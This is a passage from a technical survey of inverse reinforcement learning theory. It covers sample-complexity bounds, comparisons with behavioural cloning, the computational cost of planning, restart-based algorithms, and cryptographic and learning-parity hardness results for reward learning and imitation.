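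- The loss curves upwards in every direction at θ*. In other words, the matrix H of second derivatives of L at θ* has a smallest eigenvalue λ above zero.
- The number of demonstrations n is at least of order (C/βλ) · log(1/δ) · max(Cd*/β, B), where C limits how far the actions on one trajectory can push the expected feature totals away from the policy's average.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

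(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²).

The left-hand side is the squared error in the weights, with more weight on errors that change behaviour more. The theorem measures the error in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the expert's trajectories, of the logarithm of the ratio of each trajectory's probability under the expert to its probability under the learned policy. This divergence exceeds by at most the same bound divided by β, again up to constants, the smallest value that any reward in the class can achieve.

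Here d* is the effective dimension, tr(ΣH⁻¹), where Σ is the covariance of the feature totals across the expert's demonstrations. It measures the noise in the data relative to the curvature H. For the recharging robot, Σ and H are both 0.25, so d* = 1. When transitions are deterministic and the model is well specified, d* equals βd. It is never more than B²/λ.

The expert need not be soft-optimal for any reward in the class, but more data will not make up for the wrong features. In the previous section's example of an expert who always chooses the action with features (1, 1), the best linear reward gives that action a probability of only 26%. The KL divergence therefore stays at about −log 0.26 ≈ 1.34 however many demonstrations the learner collects. Villin and colleagues show that a wrong value of the weight β also adds an error, proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal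 under the assumed model.

The curvature condition is a form of identifiability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss is flat in exactly the directions in which changing the weights does not change behaviour, and that these directions are the same at every θ. If the two features were the rewards r and r′ of the two-state machine, only the sum of their weights would affect behaviour, and the loss would be flat along (1, −1). The learner can remove these directions by projection and apply the theorem to the remaining ones.

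Coverage still matters, but now through λ. The matrix H averages over trajectories of the soft-optimal policy, so a feature that matters only in rarely visited states adds little curvature. The older assumption required coverage of every state, including states irrelevant to the weights.

### Why the curvature changes slowly

The tilted-loss argument requires L to stay curved between θ* and θ̂. The proof shows this by bounding the third derivatives of L in terms of the second. Let Z be the amount of each feature that the chosen action leads to, minus the policy's average from that state, summed over the steps of a trajectory. The second derivatives of L are averages of products of two components of Z, divided by β, and the third derivatives are averages of products of three, divided by β². Since the length of Z is at most C, the third derivative in any direction is at most C/β times the second,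 a property statisticians call pseudo-self-concordance.

Moving the weights by β/C therefore changes the curvature by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Inside that region, the error in the weights is at most about 1.6 times the error in the feature totals, with both measured in units that depend on H. The minimum on n ensures that θ̂ is inside the region. A standard concentration inequality then completes the proof by showing that the squared error in the feature totals is of order d*/n.

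### Ten features, with numbers

With β = 1, ten features, a well-specified model, deterministic transitions and 95% confidence, d* = 10 and log(1/0.05) ≈ 3, so the leading term is about 30/n up to constants. Including the constants from the proof gives about 370/n for the squared error in the weights and 230/n for the KL divergence. These figures are cautious, since in large samples the weighted squared error averages 10/n and, by the usual normal approximation, stays below about 18/n in 95% of cases.

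The minimum on n can be the harder requirement. With the proof's constants, it is about 2,950 × B²/λ in this example. B²/λ is never less than d*, so it is at least 10 here, and the theorem applies only with at least about 29,500 demonstrations. With that many, the bound on the squared error in the weights is already about 0.0125. If the least curved direction has a tenth of the greatest possible curvature, the minimum rises to 295,000.

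Random transitions can raise the minimum number of demonstrations much further. This minimum scales with C², and the general bound on C is 2TB, compared with 2B for deterministic transitions. With a horizon of T = 100 steps, the minimum could therefore be 10,000 times larger, and any increase in d* would raise it further.

The recharging robot example shows why more demonstrations are needed when curvature is low. Its curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of recharging, and the same constants give a minimum of about 74/λ demonstrations.

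| True weight θ | Frequency of the rarer choice | Curvature λ | Minimum n at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 21 | 0.045 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 0.0066 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.000045 | 1,600,000 |

The learner estimates how strong a preference is from how often the rarer choice appears. If the robot recharges 1,000 times out of 1,000, the learner can tell that θ is large but can hardly tell 10 from 20. For the larger weights in the table, the minimum is roughly the number of demonstrations needed for the rarer choice to appear 74 times.

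Weighting the squared error by H hides some of the error in θ. With 20,000 demonstrations, the typical error in θ is about 0.014 if the true weight is 0 and 0.087 if it is 5, but the weighted squared error is the same in both cases. The theorem is therefore least helpful for recovering the reward of a highly skilled expert, who almost never takes an inferior action.

The minimum n is sufficient but probably far from necessary. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a version of the theorem that holds for every n, but its KL bound has an extra factor that grows with C times the largest allowed weight, divided by β. A maze experiment by Villin and colleagues adds some indirect evidence. In their theorem, a similar condition sets the length of the initial cycling phase, but in the experiment a variant that skipped this phase did as well with 20 trajectories as plain cycling did with 100. They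 suggest that their selection rule may cover the missing directions first even without the phase, so the result may not carry over to a learner with a single environment.

### A lower bound of the same order

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no estimator can improve on the 1/n rate when n is large, even if the true weights are already known to lie in some small region. However small the region, it contains weights for which the estimator has at least a 50% chance of a weighted squared error above cβd/n, where c is a constant.

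The proof places at least 8^d weight vectors in a tiny ellipsoid. They are far enough apart that an estimator with a smaller error could identify the true one, but close enough together that n demonstrations do not contain enough information to identify it reliably.

With deterministic transitions and a well-specified model, d* = βd, so the upper and lower bounds scale the same way with β, d and n, apart from logarithmic factors, but their constants differ. The proof gives c ≈ 0.00014, so in the ten-feature example the lower bound is about 0.0014/n and the upper bound is about 250,000 times larger. With random transitions, d* can exceed βd, and then the bounds may also scale differently.

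### What random transitions do to the two objectives

The maximum-likelihood IRL loss is the min-max loss plus the sum derived in the previous section, which measures how lucky each transition was. The two methods can therefore differ only when transitions are random, and in that case min-max IRL may need more demonstrations.

Suppose that after each of the robot's decisions, a coin toss that it cannot influence adds or subtracts one unit of the same feature. The tosses carry no information about the robot's preferences, and maximum-likelihood IRL ignores them because it uses only the probabilities of the robot's actions. Min-max IRL matches feature totals, so a run of unlucky tosses shifts its estimate. With θ = 0, the tosses raise the variance of the totals from 0.25 to 1.25 while the curvature stays at 0.25, so d* rises from 1 to 5. Min-max IRL then needs about five times as many demonstrations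 for the same accuracy. If each toss is worth three units, it needs 37 times as many.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, in general, d* for a well-specified model equals βd plus a term for the variance from the transitions. For maximum likelihood, the corresponding number is d, which is the ideal once both numbers are in the same units.

In the coin example, a learner who knows the environment could subtract the tosses from the totals. In general, this correction is the sum by which the two losses differ, and it depends on the value function of the reward the learner is still trying to find. Adding it to the min-max loss gives the likelihood, which is generally not convex.

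The paper demonstrates this with a two-step problem. An agent starts in state x. Action a takes it to state y, and action b leaves it in x or takes it to y with equal probability. At the second step, action a earns θ₁ in x and θ₂ in y, and action b earns nothing. In the only demonstration, the agent takes b, arrives in y and takes a. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at θ = (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 at the midpoint (−1, 3). It is not convex, because it is higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

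This counterexample does not prove that finding the best weights is hard. With unlimited data, the two losses are the same, so the likelihood is also convex, and the difficulty arises only with finite samples.

Maximum likelihood has already been proved efficient for learning the expert's behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour adapt an analysis of behavioural cloning to show that, for a well-specified model, the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the expert's trajectories and the learned ones is of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. This squared distance is never larger than the KL divergence. The result holds for random transitions and any n, but it assumes that the learner has found the best weights. If the model is misspecified, the bound also depends on the largest ratio, over all trajectories, of the expert's probability to the model's, which can be infinite.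 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect a similar result for the error in the weights but leave the proof to future work.

### Can one algorithm be efficient and tractable?

In May 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour left open whether any algorithm for entropy-regularised IRL is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable when transitions are random, even with finitely many states.

The question still appears to be open. In November 2026, Villin and colleagues extended the 1/n rate to several environments, but they kept the min-max loss, and their effective dimension reaches its ideal value only when transitions are deterministic. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) obtain a rate of 1/n in demonstrations and 1/K in K episodes of interaction, for convex classes of rewards that need not be linear. Their theorem bounds a gap in a regularised game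 between a policy and a reward, not the error in the weights or the KL divergence.

Economists have a partial answer for large samples. *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2002) introduces a method that starts with a direct estimate of the probability of each choice in each state. The method then alternates between estimating the reward with those probabilities held fixed and updating the probabilities. When the probabilities are fixed and the reward is linear, the value of each action is linear in θ, so estimating θ is a logistic regression, which is convex. Every estimator in the sequence has the same large-sample distribution as the maximum-likelihood estimator. Kasahara and Shimotsu later proposed a variant that converges faster, still without solving the full planning problem at each iteration.

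These results apply as n grows without limit, so they do not establish how many demonstrations are enough. In Aguirregabiria and Mira's simulations, estimators later in the sequence took more computation and were more precise in finite samples, even though they are all equivalent in theory. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan and Bibaut, 2025) derives efficient estimators for quantities that depend on the reward, such as the value of a given policy, without requiring a linear reward. Its guarantee is also for large samples. There is no finite-sample bound of order βd/n for an algorithm with a provably manageable running time.

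### When copying the expert takes fewer demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behavioural cloning needs fewer demonstrations than researchers had thought. IRL, unlike cloning, uses the environment, but the resulting saving in demonstrations may therefore be smaller than expected.

Earlier analyses counted the steps at which the clone chooses the wrong action and allowed for one mistake spoiling the rest of the episode. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite set of N candidate policies, and the total reward lies between 0 and R, they give a bound of order RT log N/n on the clone's shortfall. Foster and colleagues choose the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable and compare whole trajectories, which reduces the bound to order R log N/n. This requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step,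 and the factor T returns if each step has a separate policy. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

For a policy proportional to exp(w · ψ(s, a)), with d known features ψ and unknown weights w, cloning's error in behaviour is of order d/n. Min-max IRL has the same rate when transitions are deterministic and the model is well specified. But d is the number of policy weights for cloning and reward weights for IRL, so the better method is usually the one whose model describes the expert accurately with fewer weights.

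IRL needs less data than cloning to model route choice. Ziebart and colleagues described the preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers with 22 weights, but the probability of turning left at a junction depends on the destination and on all the roads in between. A clone with separate parameters for each junction and destination would therefore need far more data. But a driver who brakes according to the distance to the car ahead follows a rule with very few parameters, and cloning can learn that rule from little data even if no reward in the learner's class would produce it.

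In a linear MDP, IRL's advantage over cloning largely disappears. The Q-function is linear in the features φ, so the soft-optimal policy is proportional to exp(w · φ(s, a)/β) for some weights w, and cloning can use the same features. In a discounted problem, cloning requires estimating d weights, as IRL does. With a fixed horizon T, the Q-function changes with the time remaining, so cloning may require d weights for each step. In these bounds, IRL's advantage is then at most a factor of about T.

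When transitions are random, cloning can need fewer demonstrations than min-max IRL even with the same number of weights. Like maximum-likelihood IRL, cloning uses only the probabilities of actions, so in the coin example it needs a fifth as many demonstrations as min-max IRL.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that cloning with a class of policies π is equivalent to min-max IRL with the log-policy rewards described earlier, here β log π(a | s). The equivalence holds for finite data and random transitions.

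### From behaviour to reward collected

Even when the KL divergence shrinks as 1/n, the learned policy's shortfall in reward may shrink more slowly. Foster and colleagues bound this shortfall by roughly √(vD²) + RD², where D² is the squared Hellinger distance and v measures how much the expert's random choices affect the total reward. A deterministic expert has v = 0, which leaves only the second term, of order 1/n. For a soft-optimal expert, v is usually positive, and the first term shrinks only as 1/√n. When the recharging robot's true rate is 50% and the estimate is 55%, the KL divergence is 0.005, but the average of the feature is off by 0.05. If the entropy bonus counts as part of the reward, as it does in the theorem of Villin and colleagues, the shortfall equals β times a KL divergence and therefore shrinks as 1/n.

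Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a more direct guarantee for IRL when the reward that matters is in the learner's linear class. The shortfall is at most twice the largest weight times the error in the feature totals, plus β times the range of possible entropies. This bound shrinks at a rate of 1/√n if β is zero or shrinks at the same rate. It does not involve λ, and it holds even if no reward in the class explains the expert's behaviour.

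This guarantee can matter most when actions are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie showed in 2025 that, in the worst case, offline methods that ignore the dynamics and return smooth policies, as cloning typically does, make errors that grow exponentially with the horizon. Min-max IRL avoids this as long as the true reward is in its reward class and the demonstrations give a good estimate of the expert's feature totals.

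## The cost of planning and exploring inside the algorithm

Each step of min-max IRL compares the expert's feature totals with those of the best policy for the current reward weights. The learner computes the expert's totals once, but each time the outer loop changes the weights, the inner loop has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem to find the best policy.

Convexity limits the number of outer steps. If the weights and feature totals are bounded, gradient descent comes within ε of the minimum in order 1/ε² steps, however many states the environment has. A fast planner would therefore make min-max IRL fast as a whole, but convexity in θ does nothing to speed up the planner. (Maximum-likelihood IRL has the same inner loop, and its loss may not even be convex.)

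A learner that knows the transitions and can list the states can plan by value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state. Each sweep shrinks the error by a factor of γ, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 460 at γ = 0.99. On a road network with 300,000 segments, 1,000 outer steps at γ = 0.99 take about 140 billion state updates. Starting each planning run from the previous values can save much of this work, since the reward changes only slightly between steps.

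If the learner does not know the transitions, it has to find good behaviour by trial and error, which can be far more expensive.

### A tree with a million leaves

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) shows how much work planning and exploring can take. An agent starts at the root of a tree and chooses one of A actions at each of T steps, with each action leading to a separate branch. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. With two actions and 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 leaves.

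Given a trial reward, the inner loop has to find the leaf with a positive reward. Ending an episode at any other leaf gives zero reward and no hint of where to look next, so the learner may have to visit nearly all the leaves. Swamy and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, standard IRL needs on the order of A^T interactions to come within half of the best achievable value. This holds whether the inner loop optimises the latest trial reward or the average of all trial rewards so far.

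Assuming a linear reward does not help, because these rewards are already linear, with one feature per leaf. Even if the only feature marked the expert's leaf, leaving the outer loop a single weight to adjust, the inner loop would still have to find that leaf.

However, the bound applies to a family of algorithms, not to the problem itself, which is easy. One demonstration contains the 20 actions that lead to the right leaf, and a cloned policy can repeat them. A learner with a map of the tree could also trace the path back from the leaf. Standard IRL is slow here because it uses the demonstrations to choose the reward but ignores them when it searches for behaviour.

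### Starting from states the expert visited

Swamy and colleagues also use the demonstrations in the search, by starting practice episodes from states that the expert visited. Their first algorithm, Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP), works backwards in time. In the tree, it first places the learner at the expert's last state before the leaf, tries both actions, and finds that left is better. It then moves one step back, tries both actions there, and follows the choice it already made for the final step. With 20 steps, this takes about 40 short episodes instead of a million.

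In general, the algorithm draws states from the expert's records for time t, takes a random action, and follows the policies it has already chosen for later times. It then picks the policy for time t that does best against the least favourable reward in the class. With a set Π of candidate policies and a set F of candidate rewards, each iteration needs a number of interactions of order at most

log(|Π||F|/δ) · T³A²/ε²

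to reach accuracy ε with probability 1 − δ. In the tree, both sets have A^T members, but only the logarithm of their size matters, and that grows in proportion to T. There are T iterations, so the total is polynomial as well. A second algorithm, No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM), learns a single policy for all time steps by starting each practice episode at a random point in the expert's records. Its iterations have the same bound, but their number depends on the problem.

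These guarantees assume that the expert's policy and the true reward belong to the learner's policy and reward classes, and that the learner can start from any state the expert visited. They concern the value of the learned policy and do not show that the algorithm recovers the reward.

Restarting the learner from the expert's states loosens the link between the error in training and the loss in use. If the average training error is ε̄, the learned policy's value can fall short of the expert's by up to ε̄T². Swamy and colleagues prove that this bound is tight with an example in which a wrong first action sends the agent over a cliff, after which it loses 1 at every remaining step. Suppose there are 100 steps and the learner makes this mistake 10% of the time but no others. It loses about 10 per episode on average. Training from the expert's states gives the first step only a hundredth of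 the weight, so the average error is 0.001. Training from the true start would give the same policy an error of 0.1, and the loss would be only T times the error.

Behavioural cloning also has a quadratic bound of this kind, but it cannot distinguish harmless mistakes from harmful ones. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three parallel lanes, where the expert stays in the middle and the agent earns 1 for each step in the top or middle lane. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step wrongly moves down one lane 10% of the time, and its later policies go straight. A clone copies the expert by staying in the middle on the first step, so the mistake puts it in the bottom lane and it loses 9.9 in reward on average over 100 steps. MMDP chooses its first action last, after practice runs that include the faulty second step. It therefore moves to the top lane first, where slipping down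 one lane loses no reward.

### A compromise, and what to do without restarts

FILTER, a third algorithm from the same paper, starts each practice episode from an expert state with probability α and otherwise runs an ordinary episode. It is the same as NRMM when α is 1 and close to standard IRL when α is 0. The shortfall in value is at most the smaller of ε̄T² and ε̄_RL·T, where ε̄_RL is the average error per step in ordinary episodes. This bound does not show that mixing is efficient, because training on a mixture may not make either error small. Swamy and colleagues say that a stronger guarantee is hard to prove.

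The evidence for FILTER is therefore mostly experimental. Swamy and colleagues gave each learner 25 demonstrations of simulated walking tasks and of two mazes that a four-legged robot must cross. They made the walking tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER found strong policies with clearly fewer interactions than standard IRL in four of the five environments. An even mixture of starts worked best for walking, and starting only from expert states worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder.

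Unlike most simulators, a real robot can't start from an arbitrary state. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot learning to backflip, since nobody can place it in mid-air halfway through the flip. The paper discusses two ways to use the demonstrations without restarts. One is to add the expert's transitions to the data from which the inner loop learns. On four simulated control tasks, this brought the learner to 90% of the expert's performance in 140 to 299 iterations. Without those transitions, it reached that level on only one task, after 331 iterations.

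Adding data does not solve the problem in the tree example, because the learner still has to try the other branches to find out that they give no reward. Wu and colleagues therefore also make the inner loop pessimistic, using an algorithm that assigns low values to actions absent from the data. The expert's records contain no right turns, so the learner gives right turns a low value and never explores those branches. It still acts in the environment between updates, which lets it learn to recover from its own mistakes. In their experiments, algorithms that learned better from fixed data also tended to work better inside IRL.

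### Experts the learner cannot match

Restarting from expert states helps only if the learner can do something useful there. A robot may have fewer joints than the person it copies, or lack information that the person had. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the expert's policy is in the learner's class. It starts from an earlier lower bound by Jia and colleagues. With H steps and two actions, finding a nearly optimal policy in some classes of up to 2^H policies takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the class, even if the learner can ask for the expert's Q-value of any action in any state.

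Efficient learning therefore needs a further condition. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues define the policy completeness error, ε_Π, by comparing two improvements on the learner's current policy, each averaged over the expert's states. The first comes from taking the best action in each state, and the second is the largest that any policy in the class can achieve. ε_Π is the largest difference between the two over all policies and rewards in the learner's classes. It can be small even when the learner cannot copy the expert, as long as the learner has other ways to improve.

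Their algorithm, GUITAR, extends MMDP to this setting. With unlimited expert data and n outer iterations, its shortfall is at most of order

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(log|R|/n),

where ε is the error of the inner loop and |R| is the number of candidate rewards. More computation reduces the terms in ε and n, but Hε_Π is fixed by the problem and the learner's policy class. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues treat ε_Π as a constant, which makes the misspecification error linear in the horizon rather than quadratic. However, the total reward is itself at most H, so the bound is informative only if ε_Π is well below 1 and ε is well below 1/H.

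Their experiments suggest that restarting from states the expert visited is not always best. In one maze, restarting from the expert's short trajectories worked about as well as restarting from all of its trajectories, while restarting from the long ones failed. In another, a barrier blocked the learner from the expert's route. Restarting along that route failed, but the learner solved the maze when it restarted from states that a different policy had visited on a route the learner could take.

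Like the restart work it builds on, this paper is about matching the expert's performance. Its theorem does not bound the error in the reward.

### Planning less far ahead

A shorter planning horizon also makes the inner loop cheaper, as the sweep counts for value iteration show. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in its final form in 2025, argue that it can also make the result more accurate. They let the learner use a discount factor γ̂ below the expert's true factor γ₀, and bound both the error in the reward and the loss from following the resulting policy. For N recorded state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and R_max, their bound on the loss is

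2R_max/(1 − γ̂)² · √(log(|S||Π_γ̂|/δ)/(2N)) + R_max(γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)),

where |S| is the number of states and |Π_γ̂| is the number of policies that are optimal for some allowed reward at discount factor γ̂. The square-root term stands for overfitting and grows with γ̂. The other term is the cost of short-sightedness and falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. An intermediate value should therefore be best, and it should rise as data accumulate.

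The proof has gaps. The number of policies |Π_γ̂| does not depend on γ̂, although the paper says it rises from 1 at γ̂ = 0 to nearly all policies as γ̂ approaches 1. For any deterministic policy, the paper's definition allows a reward of 1 for following the policy and 0 for any other action, and the policy is optimal for that reward at every discount factor. The dependence on N is also doubtful. It comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of many samples strays from its average. The proof lets each sample change the error by up to R_max/(1 − γ̂), which makes the resulting bound worse as N grows. A rate of 1/√N would require each sample's influence to shrink as 1/N.

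This bound also allows a large loss from short-sighted planning, up to half the maximum total reward when γ₀ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.98.

The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues tested the linear programme and maximum entropy IRL on four kinds of grid environment, with γ₀ = 0.99 and ten random environments of each kind. They counted an error for each state where the learned policy and the expert chose different actions. A discount factor below 0.99 gave the fewest errors at every amount of data. Holding back a fifth of the data to choose the discount factor worked almost as well as knowing the best one. Overfitting explains only part of this pattern, because the best discount factor for the linear programme first fell sharply as data increased, then rose.

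These tests measure agreement with the expert's actions in the original environment. They do not show that the learned reward is closer to the expert's. A reward fitted with a shorter horizon may lead to different behaviour if someone later uses it with the true horizon.

### Starting from a better reward

Another way to shorten the search is to start from a cloned policy. Several experimental studies found that this helps little, because the policy quickly gets worse once the outer loop starts to change the reward. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute the problem to the initial reward. Adversarial imitation learning, a form of min-max IRL used mainly to learn a policy, usually starts from a random reward, which can make even a good policy worse.

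The proposed remedy is to set the first reward to the logarithm of the cloned policy. A soft-optimal expert's log-policy is a shaped version of the true reward, so it is an equally good starting point. It can also make exploration easier. In the tree, if the expert nearly always goes left, the log-policy penalises each wrong turn immediately, whereas the original reward gives no feedback until the leaf.

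The theorem covers finitely many states and actions and a soft-optimal expert. For N expert trajectories, K rounds, S states, A actions and horizon H, the initial reward adds an error of order CSAH²/(KN), up to logarithmic factors. C is the largest ratio between how often the clone visits a state and how often the expert does. C can be large. For example, if the clone is 10% more likely than the expert to take the right action at each of 50 steps down a tree, it reaches the end of that path about 117 times as often as the expert.

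The full bound on the shortfall is better than an earlier one for training without pretraining if N is at least of order CH√(SA)/K. But most of that improvement may come from the cloned policy rather than the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, even a random first reward adds an error of at most 2H/K, since the values being compared differ by at most H. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem gives a smaller bound on this error only when N exceeds CSAH/2. With 100 states, four actions, 50 steps and C = 1, that is 10,000 trajectories. The theorem is also stated in terms of rounds and assumes the exact value of each policy is known, so it does not bound the number of interactions with the environment.

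The experiments are stronger evidence for pretraining the reward. On eight simulated control tasks, with three runs each, the method learned at least as fast as the alternatives, which included FILTER, and on four of the tasks it needed far fewer interactions to approach the expert's performance. When only the policy was pretrained, learning was about as fast as with no pretraining. Both the theorem and the experiments assess imitation, and the starting reward is deliberately a shaped reward, not the expert's own.

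### A reward hidden by encryption

The methods above reduce the computation IRL needs in some environments. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, argues in *IRL is hard* that no fast method can work in every environment if public-key encryption is secure. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a matching private key can decrypt it.

In a simplified example, the environment publishes a new encryption key at the start of each episode. The expert sends back an encrypted number and earns 1 if the number has its preferred parity, even or odd, which is the same in every episode. The expert therefore encrypts a random number of that parity each time. The observer knows the rules but not the preference. If the encryption is secure, no fast algorithm can tell encrypted even numbers from encrypted odd ones, so watching more episodes does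 not help.

Unlike under reward shaping, the preference is identifiable here, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt one message and read off the preference. Cloning also fails because computing power is limited. With only two candidate policies, the statistical bounds for cloning require very few demonstrations, but computing the probability of a message under either policy requires decrypting it. Replaying an old message fails too, because the key has changed.

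In Kosoy's more elaborate construction, a Student watches a Teacher pursue a reward that depends on one hidden bit. A Gamemaster, which runs the environment and knows the bit, publishes two keys in each episode. The Teacher posts two messages, the Gamemaster responds with a challenge that depends partly on a random bit, and the Teacher answers it. The Teacher can answer well because it chose the random contents of its own messages. All the messages look random to the Student, whatever the hidden bit is.

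After watching a polynomial number of episodes, the Student has to take the Teacher's place. Kosoy argues that no polynomial-time Student will then do significantly better than one who ignored the Teacher. The result therefore covers acting on the reward as well as recovering it. The Teacher's strategy, the environment and the possible rewards are all computable in polynomial time, so only the inference is hard.

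The construction also includes an Adversary, whose reward is the opposite of the Teacher's and who sends the Gamemaster secret messages. One commenter objected that the result is unsurprising, since an environment that "hates you" can prevent learning. Kosoy replied that a reader can ignore the Adversary at first. The Adversary ensures that the Teacher has only one best strategy, because a Teacher with several equally good ones could signal the bit by choosing between them. Kosoy added that hostile environments do not always prevent learning, because some algorithms cope with them by acting randomly.

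Another commenter objected more broadly that computational hardness rarely stops people in practice unless someone designed the problem to be hard, as in cryptography. Programs solve many practical instances of problems that are hard in the worst case. Kosoy countered that a fast solver for all such problems would transform engineering and mathematics, so its absence is a real constraint. Kosoy also cited a result by Impagliazzo and Levin that, if cryptography is possible, some problems are hard even for typical instances drawn from almost uniform distributions.

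The construction rules out a guarantee that covers every polynomial-time environment, but it does not show how common hard environments are. Kosoy's intuition is that a typical environment would let a learner extract some of the important information about the reward but not all of it. Neither side of the discussion proved anything about typical environments. The result also depends on who is in control. Kosoy suggests that a Student who could secretly swap places with the Teacher might learn the bit by comparing how the environment responds, but only sketches such an algorithm.

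The linear methods in the previous sections avoid this obstacle because they assume that the learner can compute every feature of a demonstration. In the simplified example, the reward is linear in two features, "the number is even" and "the number is odd", but the observer cannot compute either from an encrypted message. A learner who could compute these features would discover the preference by averaging them.

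### Linear policies that are slightly wrong

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove a hardness result for imitation, where there is no reward to recover. The learner's policies are proportional to exp(θ · φ). The learner can compute all the features φ, which may depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

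If the expert's policy has this form, cloning is easy because the log-likelihood is concave in θ, so a gradient method finds a good policy in polynomial time. Cloning becomes hard when the expert's policy is only close to this form. Rohatgi and colleagues measure closeness by the squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions, which is at most 2 in their definition. They ask by what factor the learner's distance from the expert must exceed that of the best policy in the class, given enough data.

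This factor can matter a great deal. Suppose episodes have 200 steps and the best policy is at a distance of 0.001. A learner with a factor of 2 ends up at a distance of 0.002, but one with a factor of 200 ends up at 0.2.

With unlimited computation, a constant factor is possible at any horizon H. The ρ-estimator achieves this, but it compares each candidate policy with every other, which is impractical for large classes. With ordinary cloning, the factor grows at least linearly with H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that fits the policy one step at a time can avoid this growth in general, even when given the expert's exact policy. But in the example used in their proof, the best policy's distance from the expert is only 2^−H, so the limit may be weaker when that distance is larger.

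They then show that a different kind of fast algorithm could do better only to a limited extent. Their proof assumes that learning parities with noise is hard. In that problem, a learner sees random strings of bits, each with a label that says whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd. The learner can find these positions quickly with linear algebra if every label is correct, but the best known algorithms take close to exponential time when a fraction of the labels are wrong. The proof spreads this problem over the H steps of an episode, so that each action looks almost random on its own.

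If the puzzle is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the factor below a certain bound. This bound grows more slowly than any power of the larger of H and the number of features d. The result holds with only two actions and moderate weights, and even if the learner may output a policy of a different form. It does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm with a factor such as √H, or one that depends polynomially on d.

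For two actions, Rohatgi and colleagues improve on cloning with an algorithm that learns the sequence in blocks of K steps and achieves a factor of order H/K. With 1,000 steps and K = 10, the factor is 100 instead of 1,000, up to constants. The running time is polynomial for any fixed K and bounded weights, but the exponent grows with both K and the square of the bound on the weights, so the method is mainly of theoretical interest.

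This theorem does not prove that IRL with a linear reward is hard, even though soft-optimal policies in a linear MDP have the same form as the theorem's policies. The state in the theorem's environment is a growing record of past actions, and the environment need not be a linear MDP. There, the reward that makes such a policy soft-optimal is θ · φ(s, a) − log Σ exp(θ · φ(s′, a′)), where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. Because of the logarithm, this reward is generally not linear in θ.

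If the reward is linear in computable features, a fast planner is enough to minimise the min-max loss, so any computational hardness in that minimisation must come from planning. But when no reward in the class explains the expert, minimising this loss does not guarantee a trajectory distribution close to the best in the class. With deterministic transitions, the loss is the same as maximum likelihood, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error of maximum likelihood can grow with the horizon when cloning is misspecified.

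## Recovering every compatible reward when the states are few

When there are few states, actions and time steps, a learner can represent the reward as a table with one number for each combination of the three. The table assumes no form for the reward, so the learner cannot choose the wrong features. Many tables are compatible with any given expert's behavior, and the learner tries to describe all of them, which together form the feasible reward set. A user can choose among them later, once the purpose of the reward is known.

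### What counts as a good estimate

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study problems with S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps, where rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may differ from step to step. A reward is feasible if the expert's actions are optimal in every state at every step, even in states the expert never reaches. Every feasible reward has the form

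rₕ(s, a) = Vₕ(s) − PVₕ₊₁(s, a) − gₕ(s, a),

where V is the expert's value function and g is the amount by which each action falls short of the expert's. The shortfall g is zero for actions the expert takes and cannot be negative for the others. Conversely, any V and g that meet these conditions and keep r within its range give a feasible reward.

The same formula applies to the two-state machine of the first section if PV is multiplied by a discount factor. Setting V to 9 in A and 10 in B, with a shortfall of 0.9 for the inferior actions, gives the reward r for being in B. Setting V to 9 in both states gives r′, the reward for heading towards B. The learner can choose any V and g, so it needs data only to find the transition probabilities P and the expert's actions.

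Metelli and colleagues measure the error of an estimated set by its Hausdorff distance from the true set. They define the distance between two rewards as the largest difference between corresponding entries. The Hausdorff distance is then the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other.

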